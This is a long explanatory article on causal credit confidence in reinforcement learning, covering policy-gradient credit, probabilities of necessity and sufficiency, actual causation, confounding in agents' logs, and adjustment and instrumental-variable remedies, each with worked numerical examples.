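# Causal credit confidence: how to tell whether an action produced the reward that followed it, and how sure to be

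## What it means to credit an action with a reward

Causal credit confidence is how certain one can be, from the available evidence, that an action produced the reward that followed it. The phrase is not an established technical term, but the question arises whenever a learner acts, receives a reward some time later, and has to work out what produced it. The reward may be due to the action, to another action in the same run, to luck, or to some circumstance that influenced both what the learner did and how well things turned out. Researchers study the question in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), the statistics of cause and effect, the analysis of failures in language-model agents, and the psychology of causal judgement.

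Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field, called this the problem of credit assignment. A chess program has a clear measure of success, winning or losing, but each win follows a vast number of internal decisions, and the result alone does not show which of them mattered. One could divide the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions receives a millionth. Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were nearly independent of one another, and machines whose decisions are that independent are weak at solving problems. He gave the example of a system by Friedberg that wrote 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer. Whenever a program worked, the system made each of its instructions more likely to recur in the same position. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance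 would have. Minsky attributed this to rewarding instructions one at a time, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together.

### Policies, returns and advantages

In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that interacts with an environment, such as a game or a web browser. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and may receive a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule, usually partly random, that it uses to pick an action in a given state. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the total reward of an episode, or of the part that follows a given action. Many systems also shrink a reward slightly for each step of delay, but the examples below ignore this. The agent's goal is a policy that maximizes the expected return, which is the average return over all the randomness in the policy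 and the environment.

Two averages are needed to judge an action. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average action in the same state.

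Credit is the share of a return assigned to one action, and a credit score is any number a method uses to represent that share. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) found in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers share an informal notion of credit but disagree on how to quantify it, though many use the advantage. The survey illustrates the difficulty with an environment in which the first action alone determines the outcome. If the agent gets that action right, every later action is optimal because none can lower the return, but none of them contributes to it either. Knowing which actions are optimal is therefore not enough to know which were necessary.

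### How a reward changes the policy

A widely used family of training methods, policy-gradient learning, works as follows. The policy has adjustable parameters, written θ. The agent runs an episode. For each action it took, the training program computes the direction in which θ would have to move to make that action more likely in that state, and then moves θ in that direction by an amount proportional to the return that followed, minus a baseline. The baseline is usually the value of the state:

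change in θ = α × (G − V(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return after the action, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that increases the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α is a small step size.

The simplest case is a single state with two actions, left and right. The policy picks left with probability p, which rises with θ along the standard logistic curve. The gradient term is then 1 − p when the agent goes left and −p when it goes right. If p is one half and there is no baseline, a reward of 1 after going left raises θ by α/2, which makes left more likely. The same reward after going right lowers θ by α/2, which makes right more likely. The formula doesn't account for how the reward came about, so whichever action preceded it becomes more likely. If the baseline is instead one half, a reward of 1 after going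 left raises θ by α/4 and a reward of 0 lowers it by α/4. An action with no influence on the reward therefore becomes more likely after a lucky success and less likely after an unlucky failure.

The method works because these movements cancel over many episodes, leaving each action with a push in proportion to its advantage. But the cancellation is incomplete in any finite amount of training, and it gets worse as episodes grow longer and include more idle actions alongside the few that matter.

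The problem is severe in training large language models. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and the baseline is the group's average reward. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer then receives the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out that a language model agent that uses tools over many turns routinely produces more than 100,000 tokens in one episode. If one wrong tool call at the third turn causes the agent to fail, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

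Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and the end of July 2026, chosen from 92 that Zhang screened. Fifty-six propose a method of credit assignment for language models, and the other 13 make related contributions. Zhang does not claim that the survey is systematic, so there are probably more such papers.

### Skill and luck

An advantage is an average, so it hides some information, as a small example shows. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes an environment in which the agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines the reward, with one choice always giving 1 and the other always giving 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip sets the reward to 1 or 0, whatever the agent does last. The agent's policy picks each available action half the time.

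We can find the advantages by working backwards. At the end of the skill branch, the agent makes the good choice half the time, so the value of that branch is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The luck branch is also worth ½, because of the coin. The agent is equally likely to enter either branch from the starting state, so that state is worth ½ too.

| Where the agent is | Action | Expected return | Advantage |
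|---|---|---|---|
| Start | enter the skill branch | ½ | 0 |
| Start | enter the luck branch | ½ | 0 |
| End of skill branch | good choice | 1 | +½ |
| End of skill branch | other choice | 0 | −½ |
| End of luck branch | either choice | ½ | 0 |

Both first actions have an advantage of zero, which is correct as an average, but rewards have different causes on the two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action causes the reward, and the other choice would have given nothing, whereas on the luck branch the reward depends on how the coin lands.

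This difference affects the advantage of the last action but not that of the first. Li and colleagues argue that a good method should give the first action more credit for a success on the skill branch than for one on the luck branch. To do this, they propose counterfactual Shapley credit, which divides a result among actions that work together. Whether they are right about the first action depends on what we assume the agent would have done after choosing the other branch. If it would have picked its last action again at random, switching branches gives even odds of reward in both cases, so the two first actions deserve equal credit. If instead the last action stays the same, and was the good choice in both episodes, leaving the skill branch would have turned a certain reward into an even chance, while leaving the luck branch would not have lowered the chance of reward.

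The zeros also depend on the policy. If the agent learns to make the good choice at the end of the skill branch with probability q, that branch is worth q. If the first action is still random, the advantage of entering the branch is (q − ½)/2, or 0.2 when q is 0.9. Credit measured as an advantage is always relative to a particular policy. The same action in the same environment may therefore score zero early in training and well above zero later.

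### What would have happened otherwise

The two successes differ in what would have happened in the same episode had the action been different. Answering this counterfactual question takes more than a table of averages. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines as a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its direct causes and independent random noise.

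For the last action in the example, let X be 1 for the good choice and 0 for the other, let U be the coin (1 for heads), and let R be the reward. R equals X on the skill branch and U on the luck branch. We answer a counterfactual question in three steps: infer the noise from what happened, replace the action, and recompute the result with the same noise. After a success on the skill branch, changing X from 1 to 0 changes R from 1 to 0. After a success on the luck branch, we can infer from the reward that U was 1, so changing X leaves R at 1.

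Asking what would happen if the agent took the action in general is different, because the noise is unknown and one averages over all the values it might take. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking first whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and then whether it was the aspirin that stopped it. An advantage corresponds to the first question, because it also averages over the noise.

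### Three doubts about a credit score

Suppose an agent's records show higher returns after one action than after another. There are three reasons to doubt that the first action caused the higher returns, and collecting more records of the same kind helps with only one of them.

Sampling error is the doubt that comes from having too few trials. Li and colleagues give a one-step example in which the return is 100 times a fair coin flip, plus 1 if the agent takes a certain action. The action adds exactly 1 in every episode, but the coin gives the returns a standard deviation of 50. Estimating the difference between acting and not acting with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 20,000 trials of each. Running more trials is enough to shrink this error, which halves each time the number of trials quadruples. An ordinary confidence interval covers this doubt but not the other two.

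Confounding may bias the comparison between actions. A confounder is a factor that influences both which action someone takes and which reward follows. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments are equally effective, the records will show worse outcomes after the expensive one, because the patients' health influenced both the prescription and the recovery. More records from the same doctor would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading gap. Kaddour and colleagues note that when the available kind of data does not determine an effect, it stays undetermined "regardless of how much data we have". In reinforcement learning, Pignatelli and colleagues observe that action values capture a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which is easier to learn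 than causal influence but more brittle when the environment changes.

Hidden causes can exaggerate an effect, and Zhang proves that they can also leave its sign unknown. In Zhang's example, the agent sets its action by a hidden coin, taking action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, and the recorded reward is always 1. Two different worlds could produce this record. In the first, action 1 always works and action 0 works only on tails. If someone chose the actions without regard to the coin, action 1 would succeed every time and action 0 half the time, an effect of +½ in favour of action 1. In the second, action 0 always works and action 1 works only on heads, so the effect is −½. Both worlds produce identical records because each action occurs only when it would succeed, so no analysis of the records, however long they are, can tell the two worlds apart. Zhang is concerned with language-model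 agents, whose text logs may omit some state of the environment that influenced the result.

Even when the other two doubts are resolved, doubt about the single case remains. An action that helps on average may have made no difference this time, and an action with no average effect may have been decisive in every episode. For example, an evaluator might run millions of trials of the last action on the luck branch, with actions chosen at random, and find a success rate of one half after either choice. The equation R = U fits this result perfectly, but because the coin is fair, so does a model in which R = U after one choice and R = 1 − U after the other. The last action never matters under the first model. Under the second it always matters, and every success would have been a failure if the agent had chosen differently.

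More trials cannot decide between these models, because each episode reveals only the outcome of the action the agent took. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the noise. Li and colleagues assume that the noise attached to one combination of state and action is independent of the noise attached to any other. They acknowledge that this assumption restricts how one writes down the causal model, not the environment itself. No record of returns could therefore contradict it.

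Averages are sometimes informative about single cases. On the skill branch, the success rate is 100 per cent after the good choice and zero after the other. Any model that fits these rates must make every success depend on the action, so the probability of necessity (the chance that a given success would not have occurred without the action) is exactly 1. Most actions fall between the two branches, and their success rates only narrow this probability to a range.

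## The probability that this action produced this success

Suppose each episode ends in success or failure, and a coin flip decides whether the agent takes a certain action. After a very large number of episodes, the agent has succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the action and 60 per cent of the time without it. The difference, 0.3, is the action's average causal effect. If a policy takes the action with probability π, the advantage of taking it is (1 − π) × 0.3, because the policy's average success rate already includes part of the benefit.

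An action with this record clearly helps, but the agent would often have succeeded without it. The average effect therefore does not determine how sure an evaluator should be that the action produced a particular success.

### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

Write Y₁ for the outcome of an episode if the agent takes the action and Y₀ for its outcome if the agent does not, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every episode has both values, but an observer only ever sees one of them. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use the pair to define three probabilities:

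- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that Y₀ = 0, given that the agent took the action and succeeded.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that Y₁ = 1, given that the agent did not take the action and failed.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, over all episodes, that Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0.

PNS is the easiest to work out. Let h be the share of episodes in which the action does harm, meaning that the agent succeeds only without it. The two success rates then fix every other share in terms of h:

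| What happens in the episode | Share | If h = 0 | If h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| success with or without the action | 0.6 − h | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| success only with the action | 0.3 + h | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| success only without the action | h | 0 | 0.1 |
| failure with or without the action | 0.1 − h | 0.1 | 0 |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.1, and PNS, which is 0.3 + h, lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The experiment cannot narrow this further, because the two success rates and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 give only three equations for four unknown shares.

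The other two probabilities follow because the coin flip gives the same mix of episodes with the action as without it. The agent succeeds in 0.9 of the episodes with the action, so PN is (0.3 + h)/0.9, between 0.33 and 0.44. It fails in 0.4 of the episodes without the action, so PS is (0.3 + h)/0.4, between 0.75 and 1. In 1,000 episodes with the action, the agent would succeed about 900 times, and only 300 to 400 of those successes would not have happened without the action.

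For success rates p₁ with the action and p₀ without it, Tian and Pearl's general bounds for randomised actions are:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Dividing all three parts by p₁ gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds on PS. Tian and Pearl prove that tightening these bounds requires further assumptions or data. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives similar formulas for actions and outcomes with more than two values.

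PN can be high even when the average effect is small. If an action raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.3, its average effect is only 0.2, but PN lies between 0.67 and 1, because successes without the action are rare. The lower bound depends on the ratio of the success rate with the action to the rate without it, which epidemiologists call the relative risk when the outcome is a disease. It equals 1 minus the inverse of this ratio, so PN must exceed one half when the ratio is above 2.

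Courts have often used this threshold to decide whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. In litigation over silicone breast implants, for example, a federal court in California required a doubling of the risk (*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, 2025). The threshold is cautious because PN can exceed one half even when the ratio is below 2. If the success rate is 0.5 with the action and 0.3 without it, the ratio is about 1.67, but PN could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

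All these ranges assume we know the success rates exactly. With only 100 episodes of each kind, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect in the first example would run from about 0.19 to 0.41, and the range for PN would widen too. More episodes would reduce this uncertainty, but PN could still be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.44.

### Two models that agree on every frequency

We can build a structural causal model for each end of that gap. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything else affecting the outcome.

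- In Model A, the agent succeeds with the action if U is at most 0.9, and without it if U is at most 0.6.
- In Model B, the agent succeeds with the action if U is at most 0.9, and without it if U is above 0.4.

Both models give success rates of 0.9 with the action and 0.6 without it. If U is 0.2 and the agent takes the action, the episode succeeds under both models. Without the action, it would still have succeeded under Model A but failed under Model B. Among all successes with the action, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.9, so leaving out the action would have turned a third of them into failures under Model A and four ninths under Model B.

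As with the two models of the luck branch, further trials cannot separate these. To separate them, an experimenter would have to run the same episode twice with the same U, once with the action and once without. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes a general result of this kind, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Causal questions form three levels: what tends to occur together, what happens when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Information that answers questions at one level is generally not enough to answer those at the next. The last action on the skill branch is one exception.

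The problem also affects agents that make many decisions in sequence. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that knowing the probability of every next state and reward is not enough to determine what would have happened in an episode under different actions. In their example, one action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative does so with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first action led to state 2, the alternative would have led to state 3 or state 4, depending on how one models the noise.

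State 3 is a strange answer because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules out such switches, and a way of generating the noise that satisfies it. They acknowledge that data cannot test such assumptions, so the case for them rests on causal intuition.

### Narrowing the range

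The usual way to get a single value for PN is to assume monotonicity, which means that the action never turns a success into a failure. In the running example this sets h to 0, so PNS is 0.3, PN is one third and PS is 0.75. Under the same assumption, PS equals what psychologists call causal power. Monotonicity holds in Model A but not in Model B.

Monotonicity is more plausible for some actions than for others. Reading an error message will rarely ruin a task that would otherwise have succeeded, but a long search might, by using up the time allowed. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) relies on monotonicity for some of its estimates but warns that it may not hold in practice.

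A randomised experiment that finds a benefit cannot test the assumption that the action never does harm, but records of the agent's own choices can sometimes refute it. Tian and Pearl show that if the assumption holds, the success rate under free choice must lie between the rate when the agent never takes the action and the rate when it always does. Suppose the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time when it chooses freely and 90 per cent when it always takes the action. It must be skipping the action in some episodes where it would have done harm. Always taking the action fails in 10 per cent of episodes, and at most 5 per cent would fail with or without it, so h is at least 0.05 and PNS is at least 0.35.

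Combining the two sources of data can settle a case that neither could settle alone. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so on the trial alone PN could be as low as 0.125. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The non-users account for all 28 of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug therefore caused both deaths among the users, and PN is 1.

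Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to show what the method can do and set sampling error aside. Sampling error matters a great deal when outcomes are this rare. If 15 in 1,000 trial patients had died without the drug instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would drop from 1 to 0.

A more widely available remedy is to measure more about each case. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from such measurements, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which. Suppose that half the tasks in the running example are searches, where the action raises the success rate from 0.3 to 1, and half are edits, where it lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.8. The overall success rates are still 0.9 with the action and 0.6 without it. PNS is exactly 0.7 for searches and between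 0 and 0.1 for edits, so it is between 0.35 and 0.4 overall.

The change is much larger for single episodes. PN is 0.7 for a success on a search and at most 0.125 for a success on an edit, but an evaluator who did not know the task type would have given between 0.33 and 0.44 for both. Confidence that an action was necessary therefore depends on what the evaluator knows about the episode, even when the overall success rates are known exactly.

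### When another action would have done the same

PN can miss the action that caused a success if something else would have caused it anyway. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, PN is 0 for her throw, just as it is for Billy's, even though her rock broke the bottle. The same problem arises when an agent restarts a server seconds before an automatic restart would have happened.

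Philosophers call this preemption. The but-for test used in law, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the act, fails in these cases. Halpern and Pearl responded in *Causes and Explanations* with a definition of actual causation, which holds when one particular event brought about another. They require only that the outcome depend on the event under some suitable contingency, such as Billy not throwing. It is hard to say which contingencies are suitable, because whether the bottle breaks also depends on Billy's throw if Suzy does not throw.

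Halpern's 2015 version has a simple restriction: one may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. Both the event and the outcome occurred.
2. For some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the event would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event satisfies the first two conditions.

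To apply this to the bottle, we need variables for who throws and whose rock hits it. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, because Suzy's had already broken it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, no rock hits the bottle and it stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

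The answer is different when neither route cuts off the other. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, each is a cause. Under the 2015 version, only the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause under every version. A method that removes one action at a time gives no credit to either of two redundant actions, and full credit to each of two actions that work only together. This is one reason to consider a Shapley division.

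These verdicts depend on the model. If it includes only the throws and the bottle, Suzy's and Billy's throws are interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl call this dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it lets people argue about which model best describes the situation. Someone evaluating an agent therefore needs a log of which action took effect as well as which actions the agent took. Even with a good model, finding the variables to hold fixed can take a lot of computation. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large models.

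A more fundamental objection is that the equations cannot contain everything that matters to a causal judgement. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) gives the example of an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. The equations have the same form, so any definition that uses only the equations must treat the antidote like the match. Halpern's 2015 version counts both the antidote and the match as part of a cause.

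Halpern and Hitchcock reply by adding a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Survival depends on the antidote only if the coffee is poisoned, and that contingency doesn't count because poisoned coffee is less normal than coffee without poison. The fire depends on the match if the forest has neither lightning nor an arsonist, which is normal enough to count.

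It also means that two people who agree on all the equations can disagree about what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, accept this, arguing that the equations remain objective but that actual causation depends on more than the equations. This is reasonable for explanations addressed to people, whose own judgements depend on what they consider normal. It suits automatic credit scores less well, because someone has to supply the ranking, and a different ranking could change the credit even if the evidence stayed the same.

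The definition itself is also not generally agreed on. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. They are still in use, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

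### Which quantity to use

The average causal effect is usually the right quantity for choosing future actions. PN is a poor substitute because it covers only successes, which leaves out any failures the action caused. In Model B, the action is necessary for success in 40 per cent of episodes and prevents success in another 10 per cent. A training method that counted only the first group would value the action at 0.4 instead of 0.3.

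PS is more useful when a decision follows a failure whose causes are still present. Suppose the agent in the running example has just failed without the action and is about to try again with it. If everything that affected the first attempt stays the same, the chance of success is PS, between 0.75 and 1. If the chance factors are drawn afresh, it is 0.9. Tian and Pearl make the same point about a patient in their lawsuit example who has survived without the drug and is considering taking it. His risk of dying from it could be as high as 3.1 per cent, almost twice the 1.6 per cent death rate in the trial, because his history makes him different from a random patient. They add that this reasoning works better for stable factors, such as a patient's constitution, than for economic ones, where outside shocks keep changing.

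An evaluator explaining a single episode can use PN to estimate whether the success would have happened anyway, and actual causation to identify which action brought it about. The answers can differ, as they do in the Suzy example. Tian and Pearl concede that PN and PS are too crude for outcomes that arise in several stages, where the intermediate steps matter.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) makes actual causation a matter of degree. A cause has responsibility 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. Suzy's throw gets 1/2 and Billy's gets 0. The six decisive votes in the 6–5 election add up to 6, so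 these numbers are not shares of a total. They also don't depend on how likely the other changes were.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For some purposes, the relevant standard is what a person ought to have known. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but blameless if there was no way to know about the side effect. Chockler and Halpern think a moral judgement must also consider the person's intentions and other options, which neither measure includes.

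## Hidden common causes, and when trying actions at random removes them

The formulas for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both use two success rates, one with the action and one without it. In the running example, a coin flip decided which episodes got the action. Agents usually pick actions for reasons instead, and if those reasons also affect the reward, the recorded success rates are the wrong inputs for the formulas.

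Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this confounding with a doctor who gives the sickest patients the expensive treatment. The usual notation is P(R | s, a) for the distribution of rewards recorded when the agent took action a in state s, and P(R | s, do(a)) for the distribution of rewards that would follow if something set the action to a regardless of the agent's reasons. Causal credit depends on the second, interventional distribution, but ordinary records only contain data on the first.

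### Why an agent's own trials can count as an experiment

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue that the two quantities are equal when an agent learns from its own trials, because the agent has access to whatever its own policy responded to. The agent has therefore observed any factor that influenced both the action and the reward, and it can compare actions with that factor held fixed.

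They call a set of observed variables O action sufficient if it contains every direct cause of the action. When O is action sufficient,

P(R | O = o, do(A = a)) = P(R | O = o, A = a)

The proof starts from the probability of a whole episode. In a causal model, this is a product with one factor for each variable, the probability of that variable given its direct causes. Setting the action from outside deletes the action's factor, π(a | o), and leaves the others unchanged. But once we fix o, π(a | o) is a constant, so it cancels when we compute the conditional probability, and deleting it makes no difference.

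For the result to be usable, three things must hold:

- O includes everything the policy responded to, including the agent's memory of earlier steps.
- O includes no effects of the action. Schulte and Poupart mention a driving record so coarse that braking and the car's own brake light fall in the same time step. Comparing episodes with the same brake light would then hide most of the effect of braking.
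- The policy takes each action at least sometimes in the situation o.

Random choice matters mainly for the third condition. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation has nothing to compare it with, even if it knows exactly why it chose that action. An agent that chooses with a random number generator tries the alternatives, and because the generator has no connection with the environment, no hidden cause can affect both the draw and the reward. Within each recorded situation, the agent is in effect running a randomised experiment.

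Schulte and Poupart give an example from sport. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. The player knows their own health and correctly finds from their records that close-range shots taken in good health score half the time. A coach who cannot see the player's health also finds that half of the close-range shots score. But if the coach ordered a shot from close range, the player would be healthy only half the time, so the chance of scoring would be ¼. If the player had been made to shoot on the occasions when they were close but chose not to, the chance would have been zero, because they must have been unhealthy.

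The error carries over to long-run values. Suppose the coach evaluates a policy of shooting half the time from close range. When the player does not shoot, the team keeps possession half the time. With the recorded frequencies, the value V of the position satisfies V = ½ × ½ + ¼V, so V is ⅓. With the interventional probability, V = ½ × ¼ + ¼V, so V is ⅙. A coach who used the recorded frequencies would therefore overestimate the policy's value by a factor of two.

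Schulte and Poupart do not extend the result to questions asked in hindsight, so even an agent learning online can usually only bound the probability of necessity. If the action is a whole written response, randomising it does not show which feature of the response produced the reward.

### Four ways to lose the guarantee

The coach's problem arises whenever a learner uses records of someone who saw more than the learner can. In a driving example that Schulte and Poupart adapt from earlier work, drivers brake partly because they see the tail lights of the car ahead, but a system that learns from drone footage sees the cars' positions and not the lights. Some second-hand records don't have this defect. The first stage of training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used games between masters, and the board positions show a learner everything the players could see.

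An agent's own records can fail in the same way if the person analysing them leaves out something the policy used. Suppose a coding agent can finish a task by a shortcut or by a standard route. It reads each task, judges the difficulty, and mostly reserves the shortcut for easy tasks. The log of 200 tasks looks like this:

| Tasks | Shortcut succeeds | Standard route succeeds | Shortcut's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
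| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | −5 points |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | −10 points |
| All | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) | +27 points |

The shortcut does worse on both easy and hard tasks, yet leads by 27 points overall because the agent used it mostly on easy tasks, where success was likely anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The agent chose by its own policy in every task, so the guarantee applied, but only an analyst who recorded each task's difficulty could use it.

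Training only on successful episodes, a common practice, makes this problem worse. The agent used the shortcut on half of the tasks, but in 78 of the 129 successes in the log, or 60 per cent. A learner that copied those successes without information about task difficulty would therefore use the shortcut more often than the agent did. Given that information, it would use the shortcut slightly less often, on 79 rather than 80 per cent of easy tasks and 16 rather than 20 per cent of hard ones.

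Keeping only the successful episodes can also create a confounder where there was none. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent runs a check. Half the tasks are easy and always succeed, while the hard ones succeed only with the check. Among the successes, half of the checked tasks are hard, but none of the unchecked ones are. Someone comparing how long the successful episodes took might conclude that checking is slow, when the extra time came from the hard tasks.

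The fourth failure occurs when the agent remembers evidence about a hidden state that the analyst ignores. Hidden state alone does not confound the comparison. If an agent cannot tell whether a server is overloaded, its choices don't depend on the load, so the load only adds noise to the reward. But if slow responses earlier in the episode made the agent suspect an overload, it will choose cautious actions more often when the server really is overloaded. An analyst who compares episodes only by what the agent sees at the current step will then blame caution for the effects of the load. Schulte and Poupart therefore condition on the agent's belief about the hidden state as well as on its current observation.

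Their argument assumes that an agent knows the causes of its own actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also covers agents with biases of their own. It proposes decision rules that take into account the action the agent first intended, and a way of randomising that lets the agent learn such rules. If a hidden factor shaped the intention, an agent that records the intention can use it as evidence about that factor.

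### Adjusting for a cause that the log records

If the log includes the confounder z, the standard remedy is adjustment:

P(R | s, do(a)) = Σ P(R | s, a, z) P(z | s), summing over the values of z

For the shortcut log, we take each route's success rates on easy and hard tasks and average them, weighting each by that difficulty's share of all tasks. Easy and hard tasks are equally common, so the shortcut scores (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60 and the standard route (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675. The shortcut's lead of 27 points becomes a deficit of 7.5. Two of the four combinations of route and difficulty have only 20 tasks each, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference is wide, from about −20 to +5 points. The log therefore does not establish that the shortcut is worse, but it does show that most of its apparent lead came from the difficulty of the tasks.

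Weighting each episode by the inverse of the probability of its action gives the same answer. The agent took the shortcut on 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, so an easy task done by the shortcut counts 1.25 times and a hard one 5 times. The weighted successes come to 72 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 120, which is 60 per cent of the 200 tasks.

Both calculations require z to cover every common cause of the action and the reward, and to be measured accurately. Suppose the difficulty labels in the log are right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else. Adjusting for the labels would still leave the shortcut 8.6 points ahead, because each labelled group mixes easy and hard tasks and the agent chose its route by the true difficulty. Labels that were right 95 per cent of the time would still leave it nearly 2 points ahead.

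### Using an instrument

An instrumental variable can reveal an action's effect even if nobody has measured the confounder. The instrument must change how often the agent takes the action, have no connection with the hidden causes, and affect the reward only through the action. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent's instructions mention a shortcut. With the mention, the agent takes the shortcut on 70 per cent of tasks and succeeds on 63 per cent of all tasks. Without it, those figures are 30 and 66 per cent. The mention raises shortcut use by 40 percentage points and lowers the success rate by 3, so the effect of the shortcut is −3/0.4, or −7.5 points.

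The estimate covers only tasks where the mention changed whether the agent took the shortcut, and it assumes that the mention never made the agent avoid a shortcut it would otherwise have taken. Tasks on which the agent would take the shortcut regardless contribute nothing, and the effect there could be different. Dividing by 0.4 also magnifies any error, so if the mention distracted the agent and directly lowered success by one point, the estimate would be off by 2.5 points. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work on sequences of decisions that combines such conditions with proxy variables, which are measurable traces of the hidden factor, to give valid intervals for the value of a policy.

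### Inferring the hidden factor

When a hidden factor leaves traces, a program can try to estimate it from them. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four small environments: two versions of a 12-step choice between options, a walk across a 4 × 4 grid, and blackjack. In each environment, a hidden variable with two possible values is drawn once per episode and determines the best behaviour. Each step gives a noisy hint about the variable. A recurrent neural network estimates the variable from the episode so far, and the policy and value function use that estimate.

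The agent with the inferred factor scored 98.7 on average, compared with 74.7 for a standard agent, which sees only the current observation, and 98.6 for an oracle that knows the hidden variable. The inferring agent beat the oracle in three environments, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Estimating the hidden variable cannot be more useful than knowing it, so these small leads probably reflect chance or differences in training.

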